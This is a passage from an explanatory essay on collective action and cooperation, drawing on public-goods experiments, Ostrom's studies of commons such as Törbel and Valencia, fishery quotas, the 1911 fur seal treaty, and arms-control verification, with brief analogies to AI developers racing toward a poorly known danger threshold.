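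Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups. This qualifies Olson's pessimism about large groups, though the groups in such experiments are far smaller than the ones he had in mind. In Alsobay and colleagues' games, which had 2 to 20 players, group size was not among the six best predictors of how well punishment worked.

The repeated-play formula suggests that group size alone might matter less than one would expect. If the project's total return stays at 1.6 per token and everyone stops contributing for good once anyone does, the δ needed to sustain full contributions is 0.25 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.58 for ten. It never exceeds 0.625, however large the group. But this assumes that everyone notices a single defector and stops contributing in response, which is believable with four players and far-fetched with a thousand. Large groups therefore need some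 way to identify individual defectors and penalize only them.

### A shared catastrophe with an uncertain threshold

Groups might cooperate without punishment if they feared a disaster that would hurt every member. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

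Players who knew the threshold faced an assurance game. Fifteen chips each were enough to avoid the disaster, and if the others had bought their share, a player who bought one expensive chip too few would save €1 and lose €15. Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster, including all ten that knew the loss only as a range from €10 to €20.

For the other 20 groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payments, each of these chips was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, and an expensive chip cost €1, so the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen of these groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80%, and all four suffered the disaster.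 When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, more than three quarters gave less.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for where cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, so even an expensive chip is worth buying if the others do their part. If the range is 140 to 160, a chip is worth only €0.80. The students' behavior changed almost exactly where it should according to this calculation. With the narrower range, four of ten groups eliminated the risk and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With the wider range, every group suffered the disaster.

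Uncertainty of about 7% either way was therefore enough to undo cooperation. AI developers are far less certain than that about where the danger begins, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of a known safety threshold may make pacing look easier than it is. Vague warnings still have some value, because people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

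### From students to companies and states

Participants in these experiments played for small sums. Students in Fehr and Gächter's study earned an average of $34 for a session of about two hours. Executives and officials have far more at stake, and they answer to shareholders or voters who may not share their anger at a free rider.

Incentives may matter more than who is playing. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, economics training or attitudes to risk affect cooperation in repeated games where self-interest can sustain it. Most of those who cooperated seem to have done so because it earned them more, a motive that companies share. In experiments with punishment, however, students in Boston and Athens behaved very differently under identical rules, so it isn't safe to assume that those results apply to a rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

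A more serious difficulty is that δ has much less effect on inexperienced players. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by only 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. Companies racing toward superintelligence will not get to practise the race first, so the results from first games are probably the better guide. However, companies and states have long experience of other repeated dealings, and they can take much longer over each decision than students in an experiment.

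Experiments also remove several problems that real rivals face. In the lab, a computer reports each contribution accurately, carries out every punishment and usually hides who ordered it. A state that imposes sanctions on a rival can expect the rival to know who imposed them and to retaliate. Rivals in AI may also disagree about what counts as a breach.

Barrett and Dannenberg compared their results to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, under which countries agreed to keep global warming below 2 °C and then pledged emission cuts that were almost certain to miss that goal. The resemblance is suggestive, but countries had other reasons to pledge too little, including the cost of the cuts and disputes over who should pay.

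Even specialists' intuitions about punishment are a poor substitute for evidence. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict how groups would fare with punishment in 20 new versions of their game. The academics did no better than the laypeople, and both groups' average forecasts were barely more accurate than guessing the same number every time. The game was simple and had known rules. Users of real pastures and fisheries, who had to design and pay for their own penalties, offer a harder test.

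## Commons and fisheries: users who limited their own harvest

Farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel have grazed their cows on shared mountain pastures for at least five centuries without ruining them. By Hardin's reasoning, each farmer should have kept adding animals until overgrazing destroyed the pastures. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for the rules that prevented this in Törbel and in other places where users had long managed a common-pool resource themselves. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

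### Cows in Törbel

Törbel has about 600 inhabitants. In 1483, its residents founded an association to regulate the alp (the high summer pasture), the forests and the poorer land. Only citizens could use them. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider grazing rights, and the existing holders decided whether to admit him to the community. Under a rule written in 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed during the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who studied the village in the 1970s, found the rule still in force.

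Tying herd size to winter feed was clever because the feed came mostly from a farmer's own hay meadows. Hardin's herder could add an animal with little loss to himself, but a farmer in Törbel needed enough private land to feed it until spring. The rule protected the shared pasture, but it let families with more meadow graze more animals.

A local official enforced the limit. He could impose substantial fines on violators, and he kept half the money. His job was easy because all the cows went up the mountain together and the villagers counted them immediately. Herdsmen made cheese from the milk over the summer, and each family's share depended on how many cows it had sent, so a farmer who hid a cow would have lost its cheese. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials. They usually owed work on the paths and huts in proportion to the number of cows they sent.

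### Water in Valencia

On the dry plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of farmland. More than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Farmers on two of the canals met in 1435 to approve rules on who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines they would impose.

When water is low, as it usually is, farmers along a channel irrigate in a fixed order. Each opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as his crops need, provided he does not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready must wait for the next rotation. In an extreme drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

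The farmers on each canal elect a chief, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. He appoints guards to patrol it. Farmers can take a complaint against a neighbor, a guard or the syndic to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The court consists of the syndics of seven canals. They hear the case without lawyers and decide immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved does not take part in the judgment.

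The temptation to steal was strong, because a little water in a dry season could save a whole crop. Surviving records from Castellón, which had a similar system, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 opportunities a year to steal, so the recorded thefts amounted to 0.8% of opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only 3.2%. The estimate is rough, because it assumes every household irrigated and had a turn about every two weeks. Still, such a low rate is hard to explain by the fines alone, which were a few pennies at most.

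### Why so few farmers stole

In Valencia, the farmer next in line watches the one before him because he wants his turn to start on time. The farmer who is irrigating sees anyone who tries to start early. Neither makes a special effort to monitor the other, and they detect violations almost immediately. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, similarly drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated, so a man who found someone else at the good spot he had been assigned knew at once who had broken the rules.

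Monitors also benefited personally. In Castellón, whoever reported an offense received a third of the fine, and guards in some Japanese villages kept the money and sake they took from people caught on closed land. A farmer who looked around and found nobody cheating could also keep to the rules knowing he wasn't the only one who did. Ostrom saw these benefits as part of the answer to Olson's problem of who would take on the burden of enforcement. Models of repeated play in which everyone retaliates after a breach assume that players already know what the others did, but farmers had to find out, and the rotation made that easy.

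The fines in Castellón were much smaller than the value of a saved crop, so fines alone cannot explain the farmers' restraint. Public embarrassment probably helped. Ostrom's main explanation was that most farmers were willing to comply as long as they could see others complying, which is how players behave in an assurance game. The fines and patrols reassured them that others were not exploiting them.

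Low fines also allowed for emergencies. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed mountain. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening date too late. They paid their fine as a donation to the local school.

*Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2019) studies this leniency in the trial records of Mula, another irrigation town in southeastern Spain, from 1851 to 1948. A convicted thief paid for the water plus a fine that averaged 5 pesetas, about a day's wage. The judges, who were farmers, could fine up to 25 pesetas, and they fined repeat offenders more than first-time offenders for the same offense. In the paper's model, a low fine for a first offense works like insurance for a farmer who can't afford water in a drought.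 It also deters casual theft, because a farmer who steals in an ordinary week will face a higher fine if he later has to steal in an emergency.

In Castellón, by contrast, the historian Thomas Glick found repeat offenders but no large fines for them, as Donna and Espín-Sánchez point out. Penalties that rise with each offense may therefore be helpful but not essential.

### Eight design principles and their tests

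The rules in these places had little in common, so Ostrom looked for broader features that the long-lived institutions shared. She arrived at eight design principles, the last of which applied only to larger systems. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list against later research. They collected 91 studies of forests, fisheries, pastures, irrigation systems and other shared resources, and rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5. Two people rated each study, and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The average score was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine theoretical papers averaged much lower, at 2.33.

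They also examined 77 individual cases, noting whether each community had succeeded and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven. The table shows how often each one was present in the successes and in the failures. The totals vary because many case studies did not cover every principle.

| Principle | Example | Present in successes | Present in failures |
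|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Only citizens of Törbel may graze cows | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | Törbel had an inventory of its common land by 1507 | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Valencia changes its rules in a drought | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | Owners of more cows do more maintenance | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
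| Users can help change the rules | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Active monitors | Guards patrol Valencia's canals | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Farmers elect the syndic who appoints the guards | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | Mula's judges fined repeat offenders more | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets weekly | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
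| Freedom to organize | Swiss authorities accept the users' associations | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several levels of organization | Valencia's canals coordinate through a joint committee | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Each principle was more common among the successes than the failures, but some distinguished the two much better than others. Freedom to organize was also present in most of the failures. The successes and failures differed most in who the monitors answered to, although the evidence includes only nine failures. In Nepal, for example, the users of Jylachitti Forest paid and supervised their own guards. Local authorities paid the guards in nearby Dhulikhel Forest, where overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

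The ranking of the principles is less reliable than the general pattern. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier version of the review, covered 112 studies and counted cases differently. Low-cost ways to settle disputes had the best record in that version, with 44 supportive cases and 2 unsupportive ones. In the 2010 version the figures were 32 and 10, which put this principle in the middle of the list.

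Any bias in the case studies carries over to both versions. Researchers who knew that a village had succeeded may have looked harder for the features that Ostrom had made famous. They also return to the same successful places. One expert described Törbel to Swissinfo as "the over-researched village". Ostrom's reading of her own cases is also open to dispute, since many Spanish specialists doubt that ordinary irrigators around Valencia had as much say over the rules as she thought.

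Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble. Good rules could just as plausibly get credit that belongs to trust, because neighbors who trust one another may find it easy both to write good rules and to preserve a forest.

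*Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries. Outside organizations encouraged 400 randomly chosen communities to monitor a shared resource, such as a forest or groundwater, and the researchers compared them with 347 other communities. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring, and on average they used the resource less. The effect was modest, but because the communities were chosen at random, it is better evidence that monitoring helps than any number of examples of successful villages. The trials also suggest that outsiders can introduce monitoring, but they lasted only about a year, so they cannot show whether communities keep monitoring after the outsiders leave.

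Another criticism is that the principles may suit only small groups of similar people. Ostrom acknowledged that none of her long-lived cases involved users who differed greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Mula is a partial exception, because rich families there owned the water and auctioned it to poorer farmers who owned the land, yet the arrangement lasted for more than seven centuries. Size is a more serious limit, because Cox and colleagues did not formally test the principles on anything larger than community-based systems. Overuse was rare on Swiss pastures, but it did occur where several villages shared one alp without common rules, which suggests that the difficulty begins when a resource is shared by more than one community.

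### From harbors to the open sea

Fish are harder to manage than cows because they move and nobody can count them directly. In a 2025 review of 2,570 marine stocks, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that 35.5% were overfished.

Some fishermen have limited their numbers without any legal right to do so. In Maine, almost anyone could get a license to catch lobsters, but the men of each harbor treated the nearby water as their own. *Community Management of the Commons*, a textbook chapter, draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist James Acheson to describe how they dealt with intruders. The fishermen began with a warning, such as opening the intruder's traps or tying two knots around his buoy. If he came back, they cut his traps loose in deep water, where he had little chance of finding them. Areas with strictly defended borders had fewer boats and larger lobsters. Fishermen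 managed to impose extra limits on themselves, such as closed seasons, only in those areas.

This system depended on short distances. Some men bought bigger boats and had to fish farther away and all year round to pay for them. The men whose territory they entered usually let them stay, because they knew how much the intruders had at stake and feared a war over gear that would hurt everyone badly. Such informal borders are even harder to defend on the high seas, where boats come from different countries and no harbor's fishermen can claim the water.

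### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea but return each summer to breed on a few islands. In the early 20th century, the United States owned the most important of these, the Pribilof Islands off Alaska. Russia owned the Commander Islands, and Japan had a smaller seal colony on Robben Island. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare. Hunters at sea shot whatever seals they saw, including pregnant females and mothers whose pups then starved on shore. Many of the seals shot at sea sank before the hunters could collect them.

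Canadian and Japanese crews hunted seals at sea because they had little or no access to them on land. If they had stopped, the owners of the islands would have received nearly all the benefit. The owners had little reason to spare seals that someone else would shoot a few weeks later. The Pribilof herd, which had numbered in the millions, fell to roughly 200,000.

The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian sealing ships in the Bering Sea from 1886. An international tribunal ruled against it in 1893 but ordered a closed season and a no-hunting zone within 60 miles of the Pribilofs. These rules bound only American citizens and British subjects, so Japanese crews could ignore them. In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from hunting seals at sea. This put it in the worst position in the prisoner's dilemma, that of the only player to hold back, and the herd kept shrinking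 because others went on hunting.

In July 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) signed the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention. It had four main parts:

1. All four countries banned their people from hunting fur seals at sea in the North Pacific north of the 30th parallel. Indigenous hunters could continue if they used canoes and no firearms.
2. The island owners shared their harvest. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan gave 10% of its own, smaller harvest to each of the other three.
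3. The four countries closed their markets to skins taken at sea. Skins from the islands needed an official mark and certificate.
4. Patrols from any of the four could seize a ship that broke the ban, but had to hand it over to its own country for trial.

The side payments made the agreement worth keeping for the countries that gave up the most. If the harvest on the Pribilofs was 50,000 skins, for example, Canada and Japan would each receive 7,500 without sending out a ship, and the United States would keep 35,000. All three could gain because ending the hunt at sea stopped so much waste. The payments also gave Canada and Japan an interest in the herd's recovery, since their 15% shares would be worth more if the harvest grew.

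The negotiators also planned for small early harvests. The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be recovered from later deliveries of skins. It also owed each of them $10,000 for any year in which it stopped the harvest altogether. This soon mattered, because Congress halted commercial killing on the Pribilofs from 1912 to 1917 to let the herd recover.

Without the import ban, a crew could have escaped the treaty by sailing under the flag of a fifth country. With the ban, an outsider would have struggled to sell its catch, because London was the center of the sealskin trade and the four countries together controlled most of the market. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett treats this barrier to outsiders as a central reason for the treaty's success, alongside the sharing of skins.

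The Pribilof herd grew to well over a million seals by 1940. The halt in killing on land partly explains this growth, but before 1911 seals spared on land could still be killed at sea. The agreement survived the First World War and the Russian Revolution, so it meets the test of an escape better than most. It ended in October 1941, a year after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. Japan complained that the growing herd was eating fish that its fishermen wanted, and the percentages in the treaty did not compensate it for that. The United States and Canada continued to share skins during the war, and a new treaty brought Japan and the Soviet Union back in from 1957 until it lapsed in 1984.

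The four governments had unusual advantages. Seals gather on a few islands, where officials can count them, and only a few countries mattered. Skins are easy to divide and ship. Above all, a cheaper and less destructive way to harvest the animals already existed, so the agreement created a surplus to share.

### How catch quotas end a race to fish

A government that controls its own waters can limit the total catch without a treaty, but a limit alone does not stop boat owners from competing for shares of it. Suppose ten identical boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and fish until they reach it. Each catches 100 tonnes. If one owner doubles a boat's fishing power, that boat catches about 182 tonnes and each of the others catches about 91. If all ten owners do the same, each boat catches 100 tonnes again, but the boats are more expensive and the season is half as long. The fish are safe as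 long as the limit holds, but the owners are still in a collective-action trap.

Alaska's halibut fleet grew so large that by the early 1990s officials opened the main fishing areas for only two or three days a year, usually for 24 hours at a time. Crews went out in any weather, worked without sleep, and left large amounts of gear on the seabed. The whole catch came ashore at once, so processors froze most of it.

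In 1995, the US government gave each eligible boat owner a share of the annual limit, based on past catches. Crews could no longer increase their share by fishing faster. The season grew to about eight months, so crews could wait out storms and sell fresh fish at a better price. Owners could also sell their shares, within limits, and the number of boats eventually fell by more than half.

Individual quotas remove the reward for racing, so fishermen don't need to trust one another, but an authority must be able to set the total catch, check landings and penalize cheats. Someone must also decide who gets the shares. In Alaska, boat owners received a valuable right for free, while crew members and later entrants had to buy quota. Several small coastal communities lost much of their access to the fishery as residents sold their quotas.

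Quotas may also protect the fish, but this is less certain. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 121 fisheries that had individual quotas or similar rights with more than 11,000 that did not. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its record high. By 2003, fisheries with such rights were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

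Catches are an imperfect measure of how many fish are left, because they also fall when officials tighten the limit or demand drops. The comparison also has a selection problem, because the countries that introduced quotas tended to be rich and have capable fisheries agencies. Costello and colleagues tried to adjust for this by comparing similar fisheries, but no such adjustment can cover everything that made a fishery a good candidate for quotas.

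Later studies give stronger evidence that individual quotas end the race to fish than that they rebuild stocks. Chu (2009), in *Thirty Years Later*, looked at 20 stocks before and after quotas were introduced and found that 12 grew and 8 declined. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, matched 39 American fisheries that had quotas with similar ones without them and found that seasons generally became longer under quotas. Alaska's halibut fishery fits this pattern, since the Pacific stock declined for years after 1995 even though the race had stopped.

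### Mackerel: agreement on the total but not the shares

The countries that fish for mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic have also tried to divide a total catch, but no higher authority can assign their shares. Each year, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises them on how much they can safely catch. The governments have usually accepted its figure as the total, but each has then set its own quota, and the combined quotas have exceeded that total.

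The dispute became serious in the mid-2000s, when mackerel began to appear in large numbers around Iceland. Iceland's catch rose from almost nothing in 2005 to more than 100,000 tonnes in 2008. Iceland argued that shares should reflect where the fish now live, while the European Union put more weight on who had caught them in the past. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands reached a deal without Iceland in 2014, but it lapsed at the end of 2020, after Britain had left the EU and become a separate party with large mackerel grounds.

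Negotiating shares can make the race to fish worse. If past catches strengthen a country's claim, each country has a reason to fish heavily during the talks, and one that holds back may get a permanently smaller share. Alaska avoided this once it had fixed the shares, because later catches could not change them. The mackerel states have never agreed on a formula that would fix their shares in this way.

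Pressure from buyers has not been enough to change this. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, suspended its certificates for Northeast Atlantic mackerel in 2019, and the overfishing continued. For 2025, ICES advised a limit of about 577,000 tonnes but expected the catch to reach about 755,000, 31% more. In September 2025, after a much gloomier assessment of the stock, ICES advised a limit of about 174,000 tonnes for 2026.

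Three months later, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on how to divide mackerel among themselves. The deal finally included Iceland but not the EU. The four based their plans for 2026 on a total catch of about 299,000 tonnes, roughly half the previous year's figure but still about 70% more than ICES had advised.

The fur seal treaty had a source of compensation that the mackerel talks lack. Ending the hunt at sea raised the value of each seal in the herd, which helped fund compensation for the countries that stopped. Mackerel states already have efficient fleets, so a smaller catch means an immediate loss for someone, while any gain comes later and only if the stock recovers. A country that rejects its share can also keep fishing in its own waters, where the others have no right to stop it.

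## Arms-control treaties and the verification of compliance

Nuclear powers hide their weapons, so a government that agrees to a limit needs some way to check whether its rival is complying. The villagers of Törbel did not have this problem because they could count every cow as it went up to the alp.

Verification doesn't have to catch every breach. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to stop the violator from benefiting. Ten hidden warheads matter little if each country has 1,550, but a great deal if both have promised to have none. Detecting a breach and then responding to it must also take less time than the violator needs to gain a real advantage.

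### The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in November 1983, and the United States went ahead with deploying its own missiles in Western Europe, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

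Verification started with declarations, in which each government told the other what missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. Each government updated its declaration every six months and had to give notice before moving or destroying a missile. Both sides also watched by satellite, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites. For the first three years, either side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles, which were still legal, so that a satellite could see inside.

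Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. In July and August 1988, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites and Soviet teams made 31, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Other teams watched crews burn, blow up or crush the missiles. Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the yearly limits as 20 visits for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185. Inspectors told their hosts which site they had chosen only after landing, and the hosts had nine hours to get them there.

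Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors around the clock at the gates of one of the other's factories. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and checked every vehicle leaving the factory there that was long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals.

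By June 1991, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both had been deploying new ones a few years earlier, so the treaty clearly changed what they did. It did less to reduce the danger, because both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets, and the treaty let them keep the warheads from the destroyed missiles.

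Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty's ban remained in force. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, it tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests of each kind, so neither looked like an obvious breach by itself. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the two sides made no progress when it met in November 2016. The United States, which had been complaining since 2013, withdrew in 2019. It also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build an unlimited number of these missiles.

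### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so the two countries had to agree on what to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers), and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a sudden expansion.

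New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry (The War Zone, *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, 2026). Bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors had nothing to count. This rule left many weapons uncounted. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 American weapons are available for bombers.

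Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full data twice a year and gave each missile and bomber its own identification number. They sent each other more than 25,000 notifications of movements and other changes. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, and together they made 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

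Checking one missile per visit may sound feeble, but random checks are good at catching the breaches that matter. Suppose a country declares 400 missiles with one warhead each and secretly puts three on some of them. If the inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, their chances are:

| Missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads | Chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10% |
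| 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 100 | 200 | 94% |

A country could probably hide 8 extra warheads, which would hardly affect the nuclear balance, but hiding 200 would be much harder. In practice, inspectors also had to visit submarines and bombers, so their chances of detecting cheating on any one type of missile were lower.

New START changed less than its limits suggest. Russia was under both main limits when the treaty took effect, with 1,537 deployed warheads on 521 launchers, while the United States had 1,800 on 882. The US Navy later disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Russia's deployed warhead count rose to 1,796 in September 2016 as it brought in new missiles, then fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when the limits became binding. This fall is the best evidence that the treaty restrained Russia. Some of it came from retiring old missiles, which Russia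 might have done anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without the treaty.

### Inspection can give away too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspections that let each side catch cheating could also help an enemy plan an attack or design a better weapon. Inspectors who can go anywhere will see things unrelated to the treaty. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough to catch cheating and safe enough for the state being inspected, there will be no agreement.

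In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, compared with the punishment for getting caught (an arms race, say), and let S be what the agreement saves both sides together. S is also the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. With δ as the weight of the next period, as before, the state will comply if

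δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward times the chance of losing it, since cheating is exposed if it succeeds or if the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3, S = 1, G = 3.5 and k = 0.2, the right side is 0.745, so the monitor needs about a 75% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If satellites and spies can achieve that, the two sides don't need inspectors.

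If an agreement needs inspectors, the inspections also must not improve the monitoring side's prospects in an arms race too much. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 in total and an arms race would leave each side with 4.5. Under Coe and Vaynman's formulas, the agreement fails if inspections raise the monitoring side's payoff from an arms race above about 4.67, because no division of the 10 would then give both sides a reason to stay. The margin is thin because the agreement saves only 1 in total.

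The model also implies that without this trade-off states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state with nothing to hide would let in as many inspectors as its rival wanted.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three sets of negotiations. They used official records to judge how well each side could monitor the other and how much it feared inspection. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but signed the SALT I agreement on missile launchers in 1972, after satellites had improved.

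Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many people took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman draw on work by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the CIA, which had infiltrated inspection teams, was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He and his officials discussed this danger on tapes that were captured later.

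In the early 1980s, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections in negotiations over the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. The second round of talks produced a narrower plan, with constant monitoring of one factory, at Votkinsk. The factory also made a missile that the treaty allowed, so the Americans developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

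It is less clear that the better inspection plan caused the breakthrough. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted an agreement, and his government then decided that its generals had exaggerated the risk of inspections. Leaders may accept that risk because they want a treaty. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries must be willing to negotiate before verification can become the obstacle. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage, so a treaty that would save both sides money can still fail because one side hopes for better terms.

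### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of this stockpile had been destroyed. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, where the hosts may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty if they can show compliance in another way. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand an inspection of any site, but no member did so in the first 25 years.

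Some of the destruction would have happened without the convention. The US Congress had ordered the disposal of most of the American stock in 1985, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention eliminated the rest and brought in other countries. Russia had the largest stock and little money, so the United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant there, which was in effect a side payment. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, much as the fur seal treaty shut out skins taken at sea.

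Inspectors did not stop every violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that Syrian forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons program at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

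In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists believed it. Firm evidence of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. The detection lag was about 14 years, counting from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, to Pasechnik's defection. In the earlier example of two companies, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating with a lag of 14 rounds only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.95.

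The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon's advisers thought they had little military value. So the convention changed little in the United States, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. It may have discouraged other countries, but it is hard to tell how many would otherwise have built such weapons.

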